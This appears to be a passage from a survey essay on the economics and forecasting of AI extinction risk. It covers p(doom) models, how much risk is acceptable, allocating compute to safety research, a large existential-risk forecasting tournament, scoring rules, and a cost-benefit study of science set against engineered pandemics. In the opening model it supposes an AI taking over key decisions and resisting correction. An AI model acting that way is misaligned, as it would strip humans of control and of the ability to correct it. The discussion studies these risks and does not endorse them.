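*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) extends Jones's approach to several possible bad outcomes of AI, including extinction and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. People who work on AI call the chance of such an outcome "p(doom)".

Growiec and Prettner divide the path to disaster into steps. AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people arrives with probability *p*₁. It takes over the main decisions with probability *p*₂. With probability *p*₃ its goals conflict with human survival from the start. If they don't, there is still a probability *p*₄ that they later go wrong and the AI resists correction. The chance of doom is then

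*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If every step has a probability of one half, the total is 12.5 plus 6.25 percent, or about 19 percent. The best outcome, in which a well-behaved AI takes over and growth explodes, has a probability of 6 percent. In the remaining cases, AI of this kind never arrives or people stay in charge.

They then calculated how much extinction risk a society should accept if AI would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, with a discount rate of 3 percent. If extinction would be immediate, society should accept a risk of up to 45 percent with log utility, but only 0.28 percent with a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic. If extinction is certain but delayed, people should build the AI only if they would have at least 42 years before the end with log utility, or 196 years with a curvature of 1.5. With that higher curvature, people should not build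 it at all if the risk keeps rising with consumption and has no upper limit.

Most of the difference from Jones comes from how Growiec and Prettner value life. They set utility at zero when consumption falls to a bare minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth around 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. The table shows the result of putting Jones's value into their formula.

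| Curvature | Acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 45 percent | 59 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 percent | 16 percent |
| 2 | 0.001 percent | 8 percent |

Jones's value is closer to what people's choices about small risks suggest. Few people would give up several centuries of consumption for one more year of life, even if they could borrow that much. So 0.28 percent is probably much lower than what people would accept for themselves. It could still be reasonable for someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the sum of individual deaths, but that person should argue for it directly.

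The finding that society spends too little on AI safety is more robust. With log utility, Growiec and Prettner calculate that people should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The high value of life and the enormous wealth they assume safe AI would bring inflate this figure too. But actual spending is so small that even a far lower figure would justify spending much more. They also warn that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies may make the decision, and may be much more willing to gamble than everyone else.

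### Using the time gained by slowing down

Slowing down helps most if people use the extra time to make the technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building more capable AI. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of a catastrophe, here a permanent loss of human control over AI. It also wants to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival does not catch up.

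In Gan's main example, the final AI system would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows without any safety research. With all the company's computing power, researchers could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so they would need a little over 17 months to get below the cap. That fits within the 30 months allowed for development. But if safety research were half as productive, they would need more than 34 months, and no plan could meet both the cap and the deadline.

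One good plan is to do the safety research first. The company's computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts a year late, it can follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. In the example, such a plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. That is a very good trade, but it depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes the same point about slower development in general. Whether it helps is a question about the technology and the productivity of safety research, "not about preferences" such as how patient people are.

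Regulators may also know less about a technology than the company developing it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a technology that people learn about both by using it and by waiting. The company is more willing to gamble than the public, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or doesn't pay for all the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case result by limiting how fast the technology grows and changing the limit as evidence comes in. The company can still go slower than the limit, because if a company that is too willing to take risks wants to slow down, it has probably learned something that would make the public want to slow down too.

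### Where the risk figures come from

Economists don't estimate the chance of disaster in any of these models. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", but with log utility, raising the risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the best choice from 40 years of AI to none. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose settings that give a hazard rate of about 0.1 percent today, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. Gan's 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

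Growiec and Prettner avoid this problem by calculating how much risk is acceptable, but applying their result still requires an estimate of the actual risk. The personal estimates they list for AI range from less than 0.01 percent to more than 95 percent. With a curvature of 1.5 and Jones's value of life, the acceptable risk was 16 percent, so whether a society should build the AI depends on which estimate it believes.

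## How forecasters estimate events that have never happened

If an invention has never caused a disaster, there are no past cases to count, so any estimate of the risk has to rely on judgment. Researchers usually find out whose judgment is good by comparing many forecasts with what happened. This method works well for elections and oil prices, but badly for very unlikely events and even worse for events that nobody would survive.

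### Scoring a forecast of 1 percent

The most common grade for a forecast is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The main alternative, the log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The best possible log score is zero, and worse forecasts score further below it.

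| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event happens | Log score, no event | Log score, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.6 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

If one forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance, another gives it 0.1 percent, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by only 0.000099, even though one thought the event ten times as likely as the other did. The scores of two people who gave a losing candidate chances of 50 and 60 percent would differ by 0.11, more than 1,000 times as much.

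No scoring rule can fully solve the problem of judging such forecasts, because one non-event is very weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance, another gives it 0.1 percent, and it doesn't happen. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now give the second forecaster a 50.2 percent chance of being right. To reject the 1 percent forecast with 95 percent confidence, they would need about 300 comparable cases in a row without the event. Fire insurers can get that many cases from the houses they cover, but forecasters of human extinction can't, because there is only one human species to observe.

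The Brier score can also favor a forecaster who calls a possible event impossible over one who overestimates its chance. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a 10 percent chance of happening. A forecaster who says it is impossible will on average score better than one who says 25 percent, because the average penalty for an error is the square of its size, and 10 points is a smaller error than 15. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that for any event with a chance below one half, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true chance. They study earthquakes, where such errors can kill people. In the days before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed more than 300 people, the estimated chance of a strong earthquake nearby was around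 0.1 percent. At that chance, a forecaster who ruled one out would have had a better expected Brier score than one who said 0.3 percent.

The log score is better suited to such cases. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for anyone who cares about the difference between low and extremely low probabilities. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes it for forecasts about human survival, because a forecaster who wrongly calls something impossible can never recover from the penalty. But nobody would be left to penalize a forecaster who wrongly ruled out extinction.

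### How the question changes the answer

People also give very different answers depending on how researchers ask. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent, the same as in Coleman's survey. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in the number in "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

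The two estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of 750,000. With eight billion people alive, a 5 percent chance means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government that believed the higher estimate would make extinction one of its main concerns, but if it believed the lower one, it would worry more about drownings in swimming pools.

The format of the question affects the answer. People asked for a percentage tend to pick a whole number from 1 to 99, while people who have just read about lightning tend to pick a probability closer to that of a lightning strike. The second answer looks too low, even if technology poses no danger. If natural causes threatened humans with extinction at only a hundredth of the rate estimated for a typical mammal species, the chance of extinction by 2100 from those causes alone would be about 1 in 700,000.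 This doesn't show that 5 percent is right, though.

Experts' estimates can also depend on how a question is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group gave a median chance of 5 percent that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group was asked the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and gave a median of 10 percent. The second question covers fewer cases, so its answer should not have been higher. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

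Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to ignore very small probabilities until someone draws attention to them, and then give them too much weight. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) and the Forecasting Research Institute call this a "Heisenberg effect" because asking about a risk changes the estimate. One remedy under study is to ask forecasters whether a risk is larger or smaller than a familiar one. Another is to test them in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities.

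### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the most ambitious attempt so far to carefully forecast these risks. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom specialized in AI, nuclear, biological or climate risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, they joined mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's forecasts and arguments before its members gave their final forecasts.

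The organizers could pay for accuracy on questions with answers due in a few years, but not on questions about 2100. For those they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the median forecasts of other participants. If everyone expects the others to think hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. In an earlier randomized experiment, forecasts made this way were about as accurate as those made under ordinary scoring, but the researchers could check the answers to those questions soon afterwards. If everyone shares a mistake about 2100, reciprocal scoring rewards them for it. The institute also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

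In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Even a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people would not count as extinction, because about 800,000 would still be alive. Some participants may have counted such a disaster as extinction anyway, in which case their extinction estimates are too high.

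The overall medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the AI medians come from a later post by Hadshar and the institute. In the rows about AI, the experts are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9 percent | 20 percent |
| Extinction from any cause | 1 percent | 6 percent |
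| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1 percent | 12 percent |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38 percent | 3 percent |

The groups agreed most about nuclear war and least about AI, which had the fewest past events to count. They also agreed well about global warming, which has a long record and well-tested models.

Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. This makes sense, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors on remote islands, while an AI system with the goal of killing everyone could search for them. But their median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear war, disease and natural causes add up to 0.47 percent, less than half of the 1 percent they gave for extinction from any cause. This gap suggests that even practiced forecasters can't estimate such risks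 to within a factor of two, although medians don't have to add up exactly and some forecasters may have been thinking of dangers not on the list.

Waiting until 2100 won't settle whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving until then, and the experts gave it 94 percent. If humanity does survive, someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 should favor the superforecasters by only 51 to 49.

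### Four months of argument

Participants disagreed about AI nearly as much at the end as at the start, although the organizers had expected the superforecasters and experts to converge as they learned from each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look harder for evidence on their own side when no result is likely to embarrass them soon.

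The debate may also have been poor. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He thought the organizers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled that feedback usually took more than a week and that teammates were mostly anonymous. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

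A later project brought together 22 people, one group worried about AI and one skeptical, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that they came to understand each other's arguments but hardly changed their views. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds, but they expected the best of these to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

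The two groups agreed about most of the steps. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The skeptics also gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, including extinction or the death of at least half of humanity. So most of the skeptics' optimism was about timing. They thought society would have longer to prepare, which makes preparation less urgent but is a poor reason to skip it.

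### Reasons to trust the optimists

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave much lower chances of extinction than those who were worst at it. The median fell from 7 percent in the worst fifth to 0.4 percent in the best fifth among superforecasters, and from 32 percent to 1.1 percent among experts. People with this skill also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions. If they are also more accurate about 2100, the low estimates deserve more weight.

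A less flattering explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so someone who thinks extinction is likely will tend to guess too high about everybody else and score badly, whether or not they are right about extinction. Karger's group found in their 2025 paper that people who were very worried about AI did overestimate other participants' forecasts of its risks. Superforecasters also beat experts at predicting forecasts, mainly because they were better at predicting those of other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. For AI, the best fifth of experts was also only five people.

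Another reason to doubt the pessimists is that participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and disease. An expert on neural networks has no special knowledge of missile bases, so these estimates probably reflect a general outlook as well as evidence about each technology.

But the optimists' answers were correlated in the same way, so we can't use the correlation to tell which attitude is mistaken. The correlation may not reflect a mistake at all, because people who think governments handle emergencies badly should expect more trouble from every dangerous technology than people who think governments handle them well.

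The way people came to be in each group could also bias its forecasts. About 42 percent of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People who think extinction is plausible are also more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters may have a different bias, because they earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right. A forecaster could do very well on such questions and still miss a rare catastrophe.

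### What the first results showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 short-range questions that had answers by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who on average scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

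The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that neither group of individual forecasters beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change from the latest figure and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or numbers that move slowly. The median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

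The institute then checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions gave different estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. This removes one of the main arguments for siding with the superforecasters, that their skill on short-range questions makes them more believable about extinction, but it doesn't favor the experts either. Even a strong correlation would have left some doubt, since people could be good at forecasting next year's solar capacity for reasons unrelated to judging an event without precedent.

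The results for AI were less even. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI systems actually achieved. The first three results are from written tests for language models.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
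| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The four results aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised all of them. Counted as a single surprise, they favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

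However, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also expected almost twice as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as superforecasters did, and both expected far too much. The experts predicted faster change in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about the first but less accurate about the second. This helps to explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall.

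That pattern makes it risky to conclude that experts on a technology always understand its future better. But the superforecasters, who gave low estimates of AI risk, also expected AI to improve much more slowly than it has.

### Forecasts of AI risk since the tournament

AI has advanced a lot since the tournament's participants gave their final answers in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Participants in the tournament had estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1 percent chance and the median expert 9 percent. In November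 2026, the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

By the participants' own reasoning, faster progress should raise their estimates, though it doesn't prove that AI is dangerous. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI that can cheaply replace all human labor arrives by 2070. The median estimate rose from 0.225 to 1 percent among superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 percent among experts. The institute called back some participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most did not want to change their forecasts, but few people then expected the results of 2026.

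Some recent estimates are much higher. The Center for AI Safety reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk. The AI experts in the tournament had given 1.1 percent by 2050. Hubinger's estimate deserves attention because he sees unreleased systems that few outsiders can study. But it is one person's view, and someone who chose to work on preventing AI disasters is likely to have started out more worried than most. To learn how much opinion has changed, researchers would have to ask a similar group of people the same questions in the same format, rather than compare his number with the tournament's medians.

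### Can AI do the forecasting?

AI systems might beat a simple trend line even if people can't. Language models from 2023 often did little better than chance at forecasting and were badly overconfident. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced a forecasting program that it called superhuman. Critics replied that the program could find articles written after the date it was supposed to be forecasting from, and that it did worse on new questions.

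Later tests have avoided this problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants in a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute runs an ongoing comparison called ForecastBench, which adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model tested, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that if models kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95 percent range from December 2025 to January 2028.

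Much stronger models have come out since, so the gap has probably narrowed and may have closed. Skeptics point out that models do best on questions with plenty of data, such as inflation or share prices, and that a good average score can hide weak judgment on unusual political events. This objection matters a great deal here because an unprecedented disaster is the extreme case of a question with little data. Even a model that beat every superforecaster on ForecastBench would have shown skill on questions that resolve soon, and among the tournament's human forecasters, that kind of skill was unrelated to their views about extinction.

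AI could still help in other ways. A model can answer a hundred rewordings of the same question in a few minutes, which would show how much its estimate depends on how the question is asked. It could also check whether its figures for separate causes add up to its total.

### Using forecasts that disagree

Someone who can't decide whom to believe can combine the estimates, but the result depends on the method. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the skeptics in the later AI project are right, with their estimate of 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that the worried group is right, with its estimate of 25 percent. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 25, or about 2.6 percent. Nearly all of it comes from the estimate that the reader thinks is probably wrong, just as nearly all of the risk in the collider example came from the small chance that the argument was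 flawed.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and so gives less influence to a single high number. With the same weights it gives 0.17 percent, one fifteenth of the ordinary average. The geometric mean often works well when people make independent errors about the same quantity. But if a reader thinks one of the two groups is right, the ordinary average is correct because it follows from the rules of probability.

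Adding more experts may not help as much as expected. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors seem to have very heavy tails. The average of such errors may never stabilize as more are added, for the same reason that the average size of past wars doesn't. A median is more stable, but it doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are, which is the most important information if a few pessimists know something the others don't.

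Some decisions don't depend on which forecasters we trust. Bostrom's break-even probability for building superintelligence was 97 percent if we count only people alive now, and about 0.14 percent if we also count a million years of future generations who gain nothing from it. The superforecasters' 1 percent and the experts' 6 percent, which assume that human-level AI arrives, both lie between these figures. By either estimate, the gamble looks good for people alive now but bad once those future generations count. Only the skeptics' 0.1 percent is low enough, by a small margin, for the gamble to look good in both cases.

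Other decisions do depend on whose forecast is used. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, a society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent in exchange for growth of 10 percent a year. It should go ahead if it uses the superforecasters' estimate of that risk, but not if it uses the experts'.

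## A full cost-benefit test: science and engineered pandemics

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether faster science would do more good than harm. The question matters for his work at Coefficient Giving, where he manages grants meant to make science as a whole more productive, for example by finding better ways for agencies to choose projects. Nobody can limit such improvements to harmless research. If they bring cures forward by a year, they may also bring forward a way for a small group to engineer a virus deadlier than any in nature.

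Someone in that job would probably like to find that faster science is good. But Clancy publishes his assumptions in enough detail for readers to change them, and some reasonable changes reverse his answer.

### One year without science

Clancy compares a world where science carries on as usual with one where it stops for a year and then resumes. The method comes from Jones and Summers, who imagined stopping all research and development. Clancy stops only science, meaning research into how the world works. He also adds a benefit of stopping, which is that the discoveries that make engineered pandemics possible would come a year later.

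Losing a year of science would make people slightly poorer. American income per person grows by about 2 percent a year, and Clancy attributes half of that to technology. About a quarter of American patents cite a scientific paper, and many others cite patents that do. He assumes the loss would cut technology's contribution to growth from 1 percent to 0.75 percent for one year. Income would then be about 0.25 percent lower in every later year than it would have been.

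People would also die slightly younger if we lost a year of science. Clancy attributes half of the gains in life expectancy directly to science and half to rising incomes, which also depend partly on science. He concludes that the lost year would set health back by about seven months.

These losses would take decades to appear. A discovery typically takes about 20 years to lead to an invention, and Clancy estimates that another 54 years pass before the invention reaches the average person worldwide. A new virus could cross borders in weeks, so he assumes that the danger starts much sooner, about 15 years after he drafted the report in 2023. He calls the dangerous period the "time of perils" and uses the phrase only for biological dangers.

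He also allows for a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a useful guide. Most of this, 1.6 percentage points, is the chance that AI transforms society. Nobody can say whether extra science would help or hurt after such a change, so Clancy excludes everything after it from the comparison. The 2 percent therefore works like a discount rate. An effect 15 years away keeps about 74 percent of its weight, and one 74 years away keeps 22 percent.

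Clancy explains the calculation by imagining a parent who can delay the time of perils by a year. Suppose it would begin when the parent's child is born and add *d* to everyone's chance of dying each year. One extra year of danger means an expected loss of 2*d* lives, because if the child dies, the grandchild will never exist. The benefits of science come so late that they reach only the grandchild. Clancy values a year of healthy life at two years of income, so 0.25 percent more income raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by 0.125 percent. Better health adds another 0.26 percent. The harm equals the benefit when 2*d* is about 0.39 percent, or *d* is about 0.19 percent.

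Jones valued a year of life at six years of consumption rather than two. Using six makes little difference: the extra income would be worth only 0.04 percent and the break-even *d* would be about 0.15 percent. Clancy's full model covers the whole world's population instead of one family and gives a break-even *d* of 0.13 or 0.15 percent, depending on how science affects health.

### From forecasts to deaths

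To estimate the actual *d*, Clancy used the tournament's questions about pandemics that kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The table gives the median answers.

| Pandemic that kills over 1 percent of people | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered, by 2030 | 0.25 percent | 1.22 percent |
| Engineered, by 2050 | 1.5 percent | 8 percent |
| Engineered, by 2100 | 4 percent | 10.25 percent |
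| Not engineered, by 2050 | 1.69 percent | 5 percent |

Both groups expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to rise after 2030, which fits the idea of a time of perils. Clancy calls this weak evidence because the changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters and there were only 14 biosecurity experts.

He then turned the forecasts into death rates, raising them slightly to allow for the chance that AI or another disaster changes the world before a pandemic can happen. He looked for a single jump in the yearly risk that would roughly fit the answers. The risk rises from 0.04 to 0.08 percent in about 2038 for the superforecasters, and from 0.18 to 0.58 percent in about 2037 for the experts. He assumed that a pandemic that kills between 1 and 10 percent of people kills 2 percent on average, and that a worse one that leaves survivors kills 20 percent.

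The resulting increase in everyone's yearly risk of death is 0.0021 percentage points based on the superforecasters' estimates and 0.0385 based on the experts'. In a world of eight billion people, that means about 170,000 and 3.1 million extra deaths a year, respectively. Covid-19 killed roughly 0.1 percent of the world's people in 2021. The superforecasters' figure equals one more such year every 48 years, and the experts' equals one every two and a half years. To reach the break-even rate, engineered pandemics would have to kill more people every year than Covid-19 did in 2021.

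Even if the two kinds of pandemic were more severe than guessed, killing an average of 5 and 50 percent of people instead of 2 and 20 percent, the experts' figure would rise to only about 0.06 percent, less than half the break-even rate.

Clancy compares the return on science with the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In the simple version of his model, a year of science permanently raises population growth, so its benefits build up for centuries. In the more realistic version, the number of births stays constant and medical progress gradually slows.

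| Forecast of the danger | Return, simple version | Return, realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 326 | 68 |
| Experts | 239 | 48 |

Clancy prefers the realistic version and settles on a return of about 60. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, he put it at 70 and described checking whether gains of this size were plausible. His model implies that 40 years of technological progress should make a person's life 20 to 30 percent better. He was 40, so he listed changes in his own life, such as remote work, audiobooks and mRNA vaccines, and decided the figure was about right. This is weak evidence, but the estimate would have been more worrying if he could think of almost nothing.

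If we ignore extinction, science easily passes the cost-benefit test. Even by the experts' forecast, the danger from engineered pandemics cancels less than a third of science's value.

### Adding extinction

More than half of the extra deaths in the experts' forecast come from pandemics that kill everyone. So far, the model gives human extinction the same weight as the same number of deaths across many smaller pandemics. But if everyone dies, humanity also loses whatever would have followed the next great change in the world.

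Clancy measures this loss in years of present welfare, each equal to one year of welfare for everyone now alive. Let *G* be the gain from a year of science, *x* the added chance of extinction from one more year in the time of perils, and *F* the value of the future after the next great change. To a close approximation, faster science is worth the risk if *G* is larger than *x* × *F*.

In the realistic version, *G* is about 0.03 years with the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.02 with the experts', so a year of science is worth about 11 or 8 days of the world's present welfare. These gains are small because science improves each person's life by a fraction of a percent, decades from now. Dividing *G* by *x* gives the value of the future at which faster science breaks even. The ranges in the table cover both versions of the model.

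| Forecast | Added chance of extinction per year | Faster science does net harm if the future is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016 percent | 20,000 to 100,000 years of present welfare |
| Experts | 0.02286 percent | 100 to 500 years of present welfare |

Many people would say that humanity's future is worth more than 500 years of present welfare, so if the experts' forecast is right, they should want science to slow down. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at today's standard of living, even the tiny risk the superforecasters predict would be too high.

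People who discount the future may reach a different answer. Suppose that the population stays constant and incomes keep growing by 1 percent a year. In the realistic version, faster science is harmful at discount rates below 1.4 percent under the experts' forecast, and below 0.05 percent under the superforecasters' forecast. Davidson used 0.2 percent in his report on the returns to research. At that rate, the future is worth about 1,700 years of present welfare, and someone who agrees with him would favor slowing science down if the experts are right and speeding it up if the superforecasters are.

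The answer therefore depends mostly on the extinction forecasts, which are the weakest part of the evidence. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organizers kept the extinction question out of the main tournament because they worried that discussing it would spread dangerous information. They asked it only in a separate survey at the beginning and end. The experts' median answer for extinction by 2100 was 1 percent both times, but the superforecasters' fell from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. If Clancy had used the superforecasters' first answer, the length of future needed for faster science to break even in the realistic version would have been about 1,900 years instead of 19,000.

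### How Clancy reaches 6 percent

Clancy thinks there is only about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He gets this by multiplying three probabilities.

He gives the experts a 25 percent chance of being right about the danger, partly because participants who predicted other people's answers well tended to give lower estimates of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute has since found that accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to estimates of long-run risk, so a 50 percent chance now seems easier to defend.

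If the experts are right, he sees a 50 percent chance that slowing science could still delay the danger. Scientists may already have published everything an attacker needs, and an attacker may only need better AI to use it. In that case, a pause would give up the benefits of science without delaying the danger.

If a pause could delay the danger, he sees a 50 percent chance that faster science would also end it sooner. Researchers respond quickly to a crisis. For example, roughly 5 percent of new scientific papers after May 2020 were about Covid-19. The experts' forecasts also imply that the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic will fall from 0.41 percent in 2030–2050 to 0.13 percent after 2050, if AI or another disaster has not changed the world by then. This is some evidence that the experts expect defenses to catch up, though they did not say why the risk would fall.

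Multiplying 25, 50 and 50 percent gives 6.25 percent. With even odds on the experts it would be 12.5 percent.

Clancy acknowledges that a 94 percent chance of a good result does not settle the matter, because the losses in the other 6 percent could be far larger than the gains. But he declines to multiply the 6 percent by the value of the future. He distrusts models that go far beyond historical experience, and sees this one more as a thought experiment that helps people check whether their beliefs are consistent.

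A 6.25 percent chance of the experts' extinction risk gives an average added risk of about 0.0014 percent. At that level, faster science does net harm if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. But this calculation leaves out the equally likely case in which the experts are right and faster science brings safety sooner. If faster science lowered extinction risk in that case by as much as it raised the risk in the bad case, the two effects would cancel. Nobody knows how large the reduction would be, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

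I think this justifies distrusting any single answer, but not leaving extinction out. Berger and Oehlsen, who work for the same funder, think extreme risks belong in the comparison however hard they are to predict. Clancy advises taking extinction seriously but pursuing safety and faster science as separate goals.

### What the model leaves out

Clancy's model includes AI as one way the world might change, but not as a danger that science could bring nearer. He leaves that danger out because AI companies, rather than university scientists, make most of the progress in AI. If so, AI is about equally dangerous whether or not science pauses, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

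That may be too simple. Clancy himself told 80,000 Hours that large language models depend on chips that companies first developed for video games and on text that people put online for other reasons. It is hard to know which research will speed up AI, and even a weak connection would matter. Even with no danger from viruses, faster science would do net harm if a year of science raised the chance of extinction from AI by 1 in 100,000 and the future were worth more than about 3,000 years of present welfare. The tournament's superforecasters thought AI was 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction by 2100.

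AI also affects the 2 percent yearly chance that the world changes too much for the model to apply. Clancy called this figure conservative because the tournament's forecasts implied less than 1 percent, but it now looks low. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI may well beat top experts before 2028, which implies a far higher figure for the next few years.

A higher figure weakens the case for science, because the danger comes before most of the benefits. At 5 percent a year, an effect 15 years away would keep 46 percent of its weight, but one 74 years away would keep only 2 percent. The break-even risk of death would fall by a factor of at least six, to about 0.02 percent or less. The experts' 0.0385 percent would then exceed the break-even risk even if we ignored extinction. But advanced AI might bring the benefits forward by helping inventions reach most of the world in much less than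 54 years.

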